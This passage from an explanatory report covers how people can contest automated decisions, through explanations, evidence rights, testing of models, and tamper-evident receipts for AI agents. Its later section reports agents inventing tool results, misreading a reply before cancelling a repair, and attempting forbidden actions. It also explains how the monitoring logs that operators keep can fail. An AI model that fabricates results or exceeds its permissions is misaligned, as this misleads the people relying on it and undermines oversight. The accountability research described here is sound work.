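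A counterfactual starts from the applicant's shortfall, which is 0.07. Each percentage point off her debt ratio adds 0.006 to her score, so cutting the ratio by 12 points, from 45% to 33%, would raise her score to 0.802. On a monthly income of 4,000, that means reducing her debt payments by 480 a month, from 1,800 to 1,320. Seven more years of credit history would also be enough, because each year adds 0.01.

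For complicated models, a program searches for the counterfactual, an altered application *x′* that the model would approve and that is as close as possible to the real application *x*. Someone has to decide what "close" means, because there is no natural way to compare 480 a month with seven years. Huang and Grote note that people dispute whether a sensible measure exists.

Which explanation this applicant gets matters, because 600 of the 1,800 was for a car loan she had already paid off. She can spot the mistake if the lender tells her "1,320 instead of 1,800", because that includes the lender's figure. "480 less" leaves the figure out, and "seven more years of credit history" suggests that she should wait. All of these explanations are accurate, and the lender chooses which one to give her.

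### Why a good explanation can leave the decision unchecked

Some lawyers see these methods as the way to comply with the GDPR. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that companies need explainable AI to meet the transparency duties that come with Article 22. Others, in several papers from 2026, doubt that the methods can do what the law requires.

The most precise criticism comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They separate three versions of a decision, which in the case of a loan are:

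- The ideal decision is to lend if the person will in fact repay. Nobody can know this in advance.
- The best decision on the facts is to lend if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* is the true facts about her, *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those facts will repay, and *τ* is the cut-off.
- The actual decision is to lend if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the facts in the lender's file.

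The actual decision can be wrong because of an error in the estimate or in the file. To have good grounds for reversing it, the applicant has to show that it differs from one of the other two decisions in her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the usual explanations do not enable her to show this, even when she combines them with sound common sense. At most, she can show that the model makes a mistake about someone similar.

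Suppose a different lender gives her a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 44% instead of 45%. If she is right that one point is too small to matter, the lender should treat both cases alike, and it has got one of them wrong. But the mistake may be in the other case, and perhaps the lender should refuse people at 44% as well.

LIME has a similar problem. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's score. If that is backwards, as it seems to be, the model's estimates are wrong for her or for some applicants like her. It might have given her 0.73 when the right figure was 0.70. She has found a fault in the model, but the lender should still turn her down. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that almost always settle the result for similar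 people.

Most models make some errors of this kind, so finding one is weak evidence about a particular case. Common sense can also mislead. For example, very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income doesn't always make repayment more likely. According to the paper, a wrong fact in the file, relevant evidence that the model ignored, or disagreement among equally good models would justify a reversal. To find these, people would need to see their data and test the model themselves.

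The result is mathematical, so it holds under these definitions, but whether reversal is the right test remains open. An applicant needs much less evidence to decide whether to ask for a review than to demand the loan.

Huang and Grote reach a similar view by comparing explanations for recourse, which aims to change a future decision, with explanations for contesting, which aims to change a past one. They think counterfactuals suit recourse much better. In particular, they consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. In the car loan example, advice to cut her payments by 480 assumes that the lender's mistaken figure of 1,800 is correct.

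Górski's complaint is about the law more than the mathematics. Some explanations give a consumer too little, such as telling her only that an AI system was involved. Others give her formulas and weights that she cannot connect to her own situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper and the consumer gains nothing. One of Górski's examples is an applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a lender's refusal, but not whether the lender was allowed to use her age this way.

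Górski therefore wants lenders to justify a refusal as well as explain it, much as a judge gives legal grounds for a ruling whatever first led to it. EU law requires lenders to judge borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their finances, so a lender justifying a refusal would need to show that each item it relied on met that standard. Górski bases this proposal on legal analysis and experience of building explanation systems. It would take a trial with real borrowers to show whether they understand justifications any better than explanations.

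SmarterArticles describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. One attempt, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), ranks explanation methods by how well they could meet the AI Act's requirements, based on whether an explanation matches what the model did, whether it holds up under small changes, and how complex it is.

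### How defenders can reply

Defenders of reasons have a good answer to part of this. Freiesleben and colleagues deal only with whether a prediction was accurate and deliberately leave discrimination aside. If the law forbids a lender to use an applicant's age, an attribution that lists her age gives her grounds for complaint, even though it cannot tell her whether she would have repaid the loan. Górski accepts that people can use an explanation this way in court. Explanations are less useful for this when the model relies on a stand-in, such as a postcode that tracks ethnicity, because the explanation will list only the postcode.

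Defenders of this view can also say that the critics expect too much of one document. An explanation only has to help the person decide whether to ask for a review, and the reviewer can open the file. Even Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error about similar people can be a starting point. Whether this reply works depends on the reviewer. A two-line explanation may be enough if she has the power and the time to look for the old car loan, but the applicant will lose again if she only checks that the score was below 0.80.

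Supporters of this view can also point to the burden on organisations. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that lenders would have to train several models, might have to expose confidential information, and would need staff to read what people send in. They answer that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an organisation which cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. That seems fair for a mortgage or a dismissal, but is harder to accept for a phone contract at €10 a month.

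The best reply is probably that the law already requires more than the software produces. After C-203/22, a company has to tell people which of their data it used, and how. A proper explanation would therefore include the 1,800. But a defender who relies on this partly concedes the other side's point, because the applicant now gets part of her record along with the reasons.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, shows what a fuller explanation might look like. The campaign group wrote it for companies that manage gig workers, such as drivers, through an app. It says workers should get the most important reasons for each decision and be told how to challenge it. The reasons should include the inputs that decided the outcome, or that would have changed it if they had been different, including the worker's own data.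 They should also give the source of each input, such as a customer's rating. They must be specific to the worker and free of technical language.

The group also wants each company to keep a public register of the algorithms it uses to manage people. Each entry would state the algorithm's purpose, how much each input counts, where the data comes from and what power human reviewers have. Rating each input's importance as high, medium or low would be enough. A company that uses a measure it invented, such as a "risk score", would have to say how it calculates the score and from what data.

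The source of each input is probably the most useful item on the list. A driver who learns that the app suspended him over a customer's complaint on 3 May can answer that he was not working that day, but if he learns only that his "reliability" was low, he has nothing specific to dispute. Privacy International calls explanations a necessary step but does not think they are enough by themselves. Even a driver who receives everything on its list has only the company's word that the complaint was the reason for his suspension.

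## The view that people need evidence and a way to test the system

The suspended driver cannot check the reason the company gave him. It may be true, incomplete, or true but based on a factual error, and he would get the same message in each case. Stewart therefore argues that people need more than explanations. They also need "evidentiary rights", meaning a right to see evidence about a decision and to test the system that produced it.

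In a lawsuit, each side can already demand documents from the other, a process US lawyers call discovery. But discovery starts only after someone sues, can take years and usually requires a lawyer. Most disputes about automated decisions are settled long before a lawsuit, in a benefits appeal, a complaint to a platform or an argument with an employer. Stewart wants people to have the evidence at that earlier stage.

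Stewart built on earlier calls for a right to challenge AI decisions. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) noted that US proposals focused on checking whole systems in advance, and argued for adding an individual right modelled on due process. Stewart's paper addresses the narrower question of what a person could bring to such a challenge.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can break down:

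1. No reasons. An employer rejects an application without saying why.
2. No evidence. A lender blames "insufficient credit history", but the applicant cannot check its figures or see how it treated similar people.
3. No forum. A platform removes a post and shows when it did so, but offers no appeal.
4. No standards. There is an appeal panel, but nobody has published what it takes to win, so the panel can decide as it likes.
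5. No remedy. A credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record as it was.

The right to an explanation deals with the first problem, and Stewart's proposal with the second. Stewart's proposal would be of little use to someone who had nowhere to take the evidence. On the later stages, Abiri argues that companies should not choose which disputes a reviewer may hear, that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that their rulings should lead to remedies and changes in policy. In Robodebt, tribunal rulings in favour of claimants did not change the policy.

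According to Stewart, people can use evidence in three ways. The refused loan applicant could check the lender's data and find that it includes a car loan she had already paid off. She could compare herself with others and perhaps find that the lender had approved people with the same debt ratio. Or she could test the system by running her application again without the car loan.

Verifying is the simplest of the three. Huang and Grote point out that a bank can catch wrong data by asking applicants to confirm what it has on file and rerunning the application if they correct anything. Testing is more useful when the data is right and the person suspects the system is at fault.

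### How the test would work

Stewart calls the proposed right "counterfactual interrogation". It would let a rejected job applicant choose which changes to her application to test. With a counterfactual explanation, the operator chooses the change. The operator might tell her that a PhD would have got her the job, which may be true but gives her nothing to dispute.

The process has five steps:

1. An operator makes a decision against someone, and an automated system played a material part in it. She has 30 days to ask for access.
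2. The operator gives her a test copy of the system, running the same model version that assessed her. If it has not kept that version, the reviewer presumes in her favour, much as a court may when a party loses evidence it should have preserved.
3. She submits altered versions of her application, up to a limit of 50.
4. For each version she gets a score, a range showing how uncertain the score is, and a percentile, which ranks her against other applicants. She does not see the model's code or the data that trained it.
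5. If a change that ought not to matter moves the result far enough, she can appeal, and the operator has to justify the difference.

"Far enough" means meeting any one of four thresholds:

- The change takes her across the cut-off, from rejection to acceptance or the reverse.
- It moves her by more than 15 percentile points. An applicant who went from the 23rd percentile to the 41st after changing only the name would qualify.
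- It moves her by more than 5 points, if she started within 10 points of the cut-off.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for words associated with age.

Stewart offers these numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust. The 15-point threshold is a compromise. Stewart estimates that about 40% of changes would trigger a review at a 10-point threshold and about 8% at a 20-point threshold, but does not name the systems behind those figures.

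The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop people from mapping the whole model. Stewart expects a standard set of 10 to 15 tests to cover race, gender, age and disability, which leaves at least 35 for people to check their own suspicions.

Regulators would also decide which changes should not matter in each field. For credit, these might include the spelling of a name or the format of an address. Some would be disputed. Stewart imagines lenders objecting that stating income by the hour instead of by the year is not just a matter of style, because hourly workers carry different risks. In that example, the regulator leaves the question to be decided case by case.

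### Maria's application

Stewart illustrates the process with an invented applicant, Maria Gonzalez, who is 58 and applies for a job as a senior engineer. The employer's screening system gives her a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time.

| What Maria changes | New score | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year, from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
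| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| Name, to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |

Maria appeals with these results, and the employer has to explain them. She wins the appeal if the employer can say only that the system learned from past data and that nobody knows why it behaves this way.

The graduation year is her best evidence, because it reveals her age and has little bearing on whether she can do the job. The other results are weaker. J2EE and SOAP are older technologies than Spring Boot and REST, and an engineer who knows the first pair may not know the second, so replacing the first pair with the second could credit her with skills she lacks. The new name changes both her apparent sex and her apparent ethnicity, and she would need more tests to separate their effects. Even the new graduation year is imperfect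 evidence, because few people with a degree from 2011 have 25 years of experience, and a model can behave erratically on combinations that were rare in its training data.

Stewart accepts that people will often disagree about whether two versions mean the same thing. "25 years" and "extensive" are equivalent only if the exact length of experience doesn't matter for the job. The two sides may be arguing about whether it does, and the reviewer has to settle that.

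### What a changed score proves

Freiesleben and colleagues' criticism of standard explanations also applies to part of Stewart's test. The system may have judged Maria correctly and overrated recent graduates, in which case the 0.71 is the wrong score.

This matters less if her complaint is discrimination. An employer that rejects someone because of her age has wronged her, however good the other candidates were. Huang and Grote argue that a person has grounds for a review whenever changing only a forbidden characteristic would have changed the result, even if that characteristic was not the main reason for the decision. They distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies overturning a decision. Stewart asks only for a review, so the test doesn't have to prove that Maria deserved the job.

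The car loan is the opposite case. Removing it from the loan applicant's file lifts her score above the cut-off, but this alone doesn't prove a mistake, since a lender ought to respond to lower debts. It becomes evidence of one because she can show that she had paid the loan off. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is otherwise sound, and a person can prove a correction that changes the result, the original decision was wrong. To show this kind of mistake, she needs one query and a receipt from the car dealer, and Stewart's thresholds don't apply.

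Some evidence is out of reach however many queries a person has. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. With other choices they would have got a model that was just as accurate overall but disagreed about some applicants. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse a particular woman while 30 would approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the minimum chance of error is

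min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

The calculation assumes that her data is correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. She could not discover the disagreement by querying that one model. Freiesleben and colleagues want operators to train the alternatives and report the split to the people affected.

They also want people to be able to submit evidence that the system never considered. If software accuses a student of cheating on an essay, she may have early drafts and handwritten notes that show how she wrote it. If the software doesn't accept drafts, she can't include them in a test of the system, so a person has to read them.

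### Who should do the testing

Huang and Grote propose a right much like Stewart's, with a limited number of queries that the person chooses. They are less confident than Stewart that people will know what to ask. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Behm knew about his condition but may not have realised that it could affect his test result. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache who knows everything about her habits but not which one is causing it.

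Combinations of characteristics make testing harder. In another of their examples, an applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but a white man with her record would have got an interview. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. Five characteristics with two values each require 31 altered versions, and six require 63, which is more than Stewart's limit.

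Huang and Grote suggest giving people case workers who know the law, the field and the system. Stewart proposes running the standard tests automatically when someone asks, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for harder cases. At a minimum, a person would have to request the tests and read the report, as with a free credit report.

Stewart also draws on fair housing testing in the United States, in which testers submit applications for the same home that differ only in a characteristic such as race. The testers are trained and usually work for civil rights organisations, rather than looking for a home themselves. Stewart concedes that the proposed right may likewise work best when used by unions, legal aid lawyers and campaign groups. Relying on such groups makes the right more practical but weakens the claim that people could inspect decisions for themselves.

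Another approach gives tools for questioning a system to the professionals who use it. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli argue in *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) that doctors, lawyers and other experts should be able to question a system's output as they work, without waiting for an appeal. They cite Google's What-if Tool, which lets users alter data and see how a model responds. They also cite a project on software for psychotherapists, whose designers wanted users to be able to trace each prediction to its basis and record disagreements.

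A loan officer with such a tool could have rerun the woman's application before the lender sent the letter. Such checks would probably prevent more mistakes than appeals do, since they do not rely on the applicant to act. But the loan officer works for the lender and does not know that the car loan is finished. Mulligan and colleagues write mainly about helping professionals use their judgement, and their approach gives the affected person no evidence of her own.

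### The study of 168 cases

Stewart also studied whether people with evidence do better. The study covers 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American. Of these, 120 had ended. Stewart counted a case as a success if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least US$50,000. Stewart classed access as "full" if the claimants got the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, "partial" if they saw outputs or could infer patterns, and "none" if the system stayed opaque throughout.

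| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Claimants with access succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases, whether the operator had given a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. In four cases the claimants had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four failed.

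The gap between 93% and 9% does not show that access causes success, and Stewart does not claim it does. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Claimants who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it ends. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they can demand records and choose which companies to pursue.

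The case list suggests a further problem, because the evidence cannot have produced some of the successes. Sometimes access was what the claimant won. CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria is listed as a success with full access, but the Court of Justice gave CK a right to information. A New Jersey case counts as a success because a court ordered the disclosure of DNA analysis software. The list also gives the 2023 Royal Commission as the outcome of Robodebt, although the government had stopped relying on averaged income alone in 2019.

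The way Stewart separated "partial" access from "none" probably also widens the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the claimants could make a specific claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and as none if they could say only that it was biased. People who can make a specific claim are likely to have a better case regardless of their access.

Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access 94% of the time. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but another researcher might have coded the cases differently. The group without access is also so small that its success rate would have doubled if one of its ten failures had been a success.

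The paper gives three different counts of failures without access, with 10 in one table, 12 in another and 13 in the case list. Its text also describes disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the list codes all three as having no access. These errors don't remove the pattern, because every version has only one success without access, for a success rate of 7% to 9%. That success came in California in 2021, when the state reversed mass lockouts from its benefits system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

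Stewart's main argument is about fairness and does not depend on the numbers. A claim ought to fail because the evidence is against it, and when it fails because the claimant could not get the evidence, nobody has found out whether it was right.

### The Loomis case

Stewart's leading example of a challenge without evidence is the case of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the less serious charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with a similar group. It scores three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis's scores were high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with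 the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in prison.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the COMPAS scores, because the developer, Northpointe, treats the way COMPAS weighs each factor as a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, rejected this argument. Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him before (12). He could have disputed any wrong answer.

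The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Reports must also warn judges that the developer does not disclose the weights, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

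Stewart codes Loomis as having had no access. "Partial" would fit better under the definitions in Stewart's appendix, since Loomis saw his scores and many of the inputs. He could verify his data but could not compare himself with others or test the program.

Being able to test COMPAS would have helped Loomis to some extent. He also objected that it takes gender into account, and he could have changed "male" to "female" to see how far the scores moved. But finding out whether the program predicts reoffending accurately in Wisconsin takes records of what many offenders did after their release, which no number of queries about one man would have provided.

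The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Many operators could say something similar when an employee makes the final decision. Stewart replies that they should still have to justify a score that changes when it shouldn't. The person deserves an explanation if the score influenced the decision. Otherwise, the operator should say why it uses the system.

### Cases lost despite the evidence

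The six failed cases that Stewart's table lists as having full access were all against online platforms. In two of them, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs blamed recommendation algorithms for spreading harmful content. Stewart attributes all six defeats to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post, although the case list also includes an anti-terrorism law for one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

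Stewart concludes that a challenge can succeed only if the person gets the evidence and the law then recognises the claim. Stewart codes the platform cases as having full access to the evidence, on the view that the courts examined the algorithms in detail, but the law did not recognise the claims. Six cases are too few to establish much. The legal point does not depend on them, though, because a right to test a system will not help a person win if a statute protects its operator.

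### Systems that give different answers each time

Stewart's test depends on a model giving the same application the same score every time. Many scoring models do, but language models often don't. They usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so an employer that asks one to rate the same CV twice may get two different ratings. If Maria's score rises after she changes her name, the rise may be due to this randomness rather than the name.

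Stewart reports that in informal tests of commercial systems, scores for identical content typically varied by 2 to 5 percentile points, but acknowledges that this estimate has not been properly validated. The 15-point threshold is well above that range, but the threshold for people near the cut-off is only 5 points, and the rule about crossing the cut-off has no minimum. Chance alone could therefore trigger an appeal.

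Suppose that repeated scores for one CV follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. If Maria runs her original and an altered version once each, the scores will differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time even if the change has no effect. If she runs each version ten times and compares the averages, this happens only about once in 200 attempts. But with 50 queries, she can test only four changes this way, because the original uses ten. A query limit that works for an ordinary scoring model may be much too low for a language model.

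An operator could turn off the randomness for the test, but Maria would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one that rejected her. The operator may also be unable to provide the right version if it rents the model from a provider that has since replaced it. Stewart wants operators to pass the duty on to their suppliers by contract.

Maria could also use repeated runs to support a complaint that none of the four thresholds covers, since each threshold compares her application with an altered one. Suppose she submits the same CV ten times, and it passes four times and fails six. By the same reasoning as for disagreeing models, at least four of the ten answers were wrong whether or not she should have passed, and the employer acted on only one answer.

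## Receipts that the operator cannot alter

Every test in the previous section relies on records that the operator keeps. A lender that noticed the finished car loan in its file could delete that entry before the applicant asked to look, and she would find nothing wrong. The tenant with the leaking ceiling has the same problem, because the management company whose agent cancelled the plumber also writes the audit trail.

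An audit trail can be wrong even if everyone is honest. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that the usual products for monitoring AI agents collect their logs from the agent's own software or the operator's systems. If a bug or a malicious instruction makes the agent misbehave, the same faulty software writes the log. Courts and businesses have long dealt with this problem by having someone else write the record, such as a court reporter or a notary.

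Several designs from 2026 try to do something similar for AI agents. A little cryptography helps explain what they can and cannot prove.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The most common formula, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single word to a whole film, into a number 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single character changes the hash completely. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) secretly edited one entry in a test log, and its hash changed from a number starting "f79d" to one starting "6a3e".

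Suppose the management company gives the tenant a hash of its audit trail on the day of the leak and shows her the trail a month later. She hashes the trail herself, and if the result differs from the hash she was given, she knows that somebody has changed the trail. Until she sees the trail, she cannot work out its contents from the hash unless she can guess them. If the company had hashed only the word "rejected" or "approved", she could hash both words and see which one matched. Designers prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it.

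Unlike a hash, a digital signature shows who made it. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular record. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. The check fails if someone edits the record after it is signed.

A company can still sign a false record, or sign one version today and a different one next month. A tenant can prove that the company changed its account by producing both versions, but only if they received and kept a copy of the first.

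### Logs and Merkle trees

An append-only log protects people who do not have their own copy. New entries go at the end, and nobody can change or remove an old one without detection. The simplest way to build such a log is to put the hash of each entry into the next one. Changing entry 50 then breaks the link to entry 51. But a person who wants to check one entry has to work through the whole chain.

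A Merkle tree is quicker. The log's software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash is left, called the root, which depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the log has eight entries. The first four are the landlord's request, the booking, the plumber's reply and the cancellation. The tenant has a copy of the cancellation, entry 4, and wants to know if it is in the log. The company sends her three hashes, which together form an inclusion proof.

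| The tenant has | The company sends | Hashing the two together gives |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 4 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash for entries 3–4 |
| Hash for entries 3–4 | Hash for entries 1–2 | Hash for entries 1–4 |
| Hash for entries 1–4 | Hash for entries 5–8 | The root |

If her result matches the published root, the log contains the cancellation word for word as it appears in her copy. She can confirm this without seeing the other seven entries.

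Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Thirteen levels hold 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so a log of 10,000 entries needs fourteen. An inclusion proof in a log of that size therefore takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes, the size that Zhang measured. Sending the hashes of all 10,000 entries would take 320,000 bytes. A proof in a log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

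The tenant also needs to be sure of the root. If the company rewrote the log and gave her a new root to match, her check would still succeed. If she kept an old root, she can catch this by asking for a consistency proof, a similar set of hashes showing that today's log begins with exactly the entries the old one had. But the company could keep two logs from the start and show one to her and the other to a regulator. They would find out only by comparing roots. Public logs therefore have independent witnesses sign each root. Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, has used Merkle trees on a large scale since the 2010s.

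### Receipts from the agent's own software

A receipt is easiest to make inside the software that runs the agent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one such system, NabaOS, which is meant to catch language models that make things up. For example, an agent might report five emails from Alice when there were three, or report emails without ever opening the mailbox.

The language model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it sends a request to the surrounding software, called the runtime. The runtime searches the mailbox and writes a receipt with the name of the tool, hashes of the request and the result, the number of emails found, a few facts such as the sender's name, and the time. The model then writes its answer and labels each claim as something a tool returned, an inference or an opinion. Finally, the runtime compares the answer with the receipts.

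Basu tested this on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 94% of the made-up tool calls and 88% of the wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each answer. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

These receipts might have helped with the leak. The plumber's reply would have been on file, and the runtime could have flagged "the work is finished" as missing from it. They are much less useful to the tenant, because the NabaOS runtime makes and checks them with the same secret key. Anyone who can check a receipt could therefore forge one, and the operator has the key. Even the protection against the model, as published, has a gap. Basu writes that the code on each receipt also protects the number of results,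 but the formula leaves that number out.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) uses public and private keys instead, so an outsider can check a receipt without contacting the company that issued it, but cannot make one. The receipts record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool, such as one that deletes a database. But the signature usually comes from a program between the agent and its tools, which the operator normally runs. A dishonest operator can therefore sign a false receipt, though it would have trouble changing its account after handing the receipt over.

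### A trusted program on the person's own machine

Zhang's paper is about people who run agents on their own computers, where no outside company keeps a log. Zhang argues that they have a "right to history", a right to a complete and checkable record of everything an agent does on their hardware. Zhang extends the familiar idea that people may see the information others hold about them, reasoning that they should also be able to see what software did on their behalf.

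Zhang built a program called PunkGo to provide this. Agents cannot write to its log directly and must submit each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and has not used up its budget, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The owner can list actions that need approval, and PunkGo holds these until a human approves or rejects them. If the owner rejects a request, the agent still loses 20% of the budget the action would have used, which discourages it from making hundreds of requests to see which are approved.

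On a desktop computer, a typical action took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. Producing an inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries in the log. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 because the program reloads every earlier hash whenever it adds an entry.

PunkGo's promise of completeness covers only actions that the agent had permission and budget for. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log recorded only the other 15. An owner would probably want to know that an agent had tried five times to get into the system files. Zhang says that logging refusals could be optional.

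PunkGo also relies on the agent to report its own actions accurately. When an agent runs a command, it reports the hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo checks their format but not whether they are correct. Anyone with full control of the computer can also stop the program and rebuild the log from scratch. This matters little to an owner who wants to monitor an agent, since the owner has that control. It matters much more if the owner wants to use the log as evidence against somebody else, or if the tenant wants to rely on a log from the landlord's computer.

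### Receipts from the service that the agent contacts

Figuera proposes that whoever receives an agent's action should write the receipt. When the management company's agent cancels the plumber, the plumber's booking system receives the cancellation, so it would write the receipt. The management company does not control that system. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which the phones of passing strangers report the location of a lost tag that has no internet connection.

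The protocol is called Sello. Before it starts, the agent receives a token, a signed digital pass that it shows to the services it uses. The token contains a public key belonging to the landlord, who is the agent's owner. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message that only the landlord can read. Cancelling the plumber then goes like this:

1. The agent shows its token to the booking system, which checks the signature of whoever issued it.
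2. The booking system cancels the visit, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of what it received and sent back, the time, and whether the result was "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt with the landlord's key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It sends the receipt to a public log.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

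To find the receipt, the landlord hashes the token and queries the log for every entry with that hash. The landlord's software then checks that each entry came from the right log, verifies its inclusion proof and the booking system's signature, and decrypts its contents.

The landlord's key is inside the token, and the issuer's signature on the token prevents the management company from swapping in its own key. If the agent told the booking system which key to use, the company could make the agent give the company's key instead, and the landlord would be unable to read the receipts.

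Receipts are small and fast enough that overhead is not an obstacle to using them. A receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the action was, because it contains hashes instead of the messages. On Figuera's laptop, it took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Those times exclude sending the receipt over a network, which a service can do after it has answered the agent.

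| Design | Who writes the record | Who can check it | Can the operator forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The agent's runtime | Anyone with the secret key | Yes |
| Farley | Usually the operator's software | Anyone with the receipt and the signer's public key | Yes, when it signs |
| Zhang | A program on the owner's computer | The owner, and anyone the owner sends it to | Yes, with full control of the computer |
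| Figuera | The service that the agent contacted | The agent's owner | Only with the service's help |

### What a valid receipt leaves open

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it doesn't show that the log's operator has returned every matching entry. If the landlord requests receipts and gets ten valid ones, the operator may be withholding ten more. The log's index may also have missed some, or the landlord may have queried the wrong log. Figuera suggests that the operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, the landlord could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs. Sello's first version requires none of these remedies.

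There is also no receipt for something the agent never did. The tenant's main complaint is that the agent closed the job without asking whether the ceiling still leaked. No service received that question, so none could sign a receipt for it. An agent that acts without contacting any outside service produces no receipt either.

*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) gives agents signed identities and records whose authority they act under. Its receipts can form a chain, but Pidlisnyi warns that a chain proves only the order of the receipts in it, not that none were left out. The proposal also forbids anyone checking a receipt from treating a valid signature as evidence that the contents are true. In a September version, Pidlisnyi (2026) adds that a valid receipt does not rule out the agent having acted by some other route.

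Sello's receipts at least come from an outsider, but the outsider may not be independent. If the management company also owned the plumbing firm, the firm's signature would be weak evidence. Figuera's defence against collusion is that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt would lack matching receipts from the others. This works better for a complicated purchase than for one cancelled visit.

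Even a complete and honest set of receipts would not explain the mistake. The landlord would see that the plumber replied at 11.40 and that the agent cancelled the visit a minute later, but not that the agent had misread the reply. That information is in the prompts and the model's output, which the operator's monitoring software collects. Figuera therefore wants owners to have both the receipts and the operator's logs, and to compare them. If the logs contain an action that no service has a receipt for, somebody should find out why.

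The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. The plumber's booking system, for example, would do extra work for the benefit of other companies' customers. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that nobody had adopted Sello. Figuera thinks this could change if regulators required a receipt format, if payment systems paid only services that issued receipts, or if customers would pay more for them. The EU already requires logs for some systems, but not in this form.

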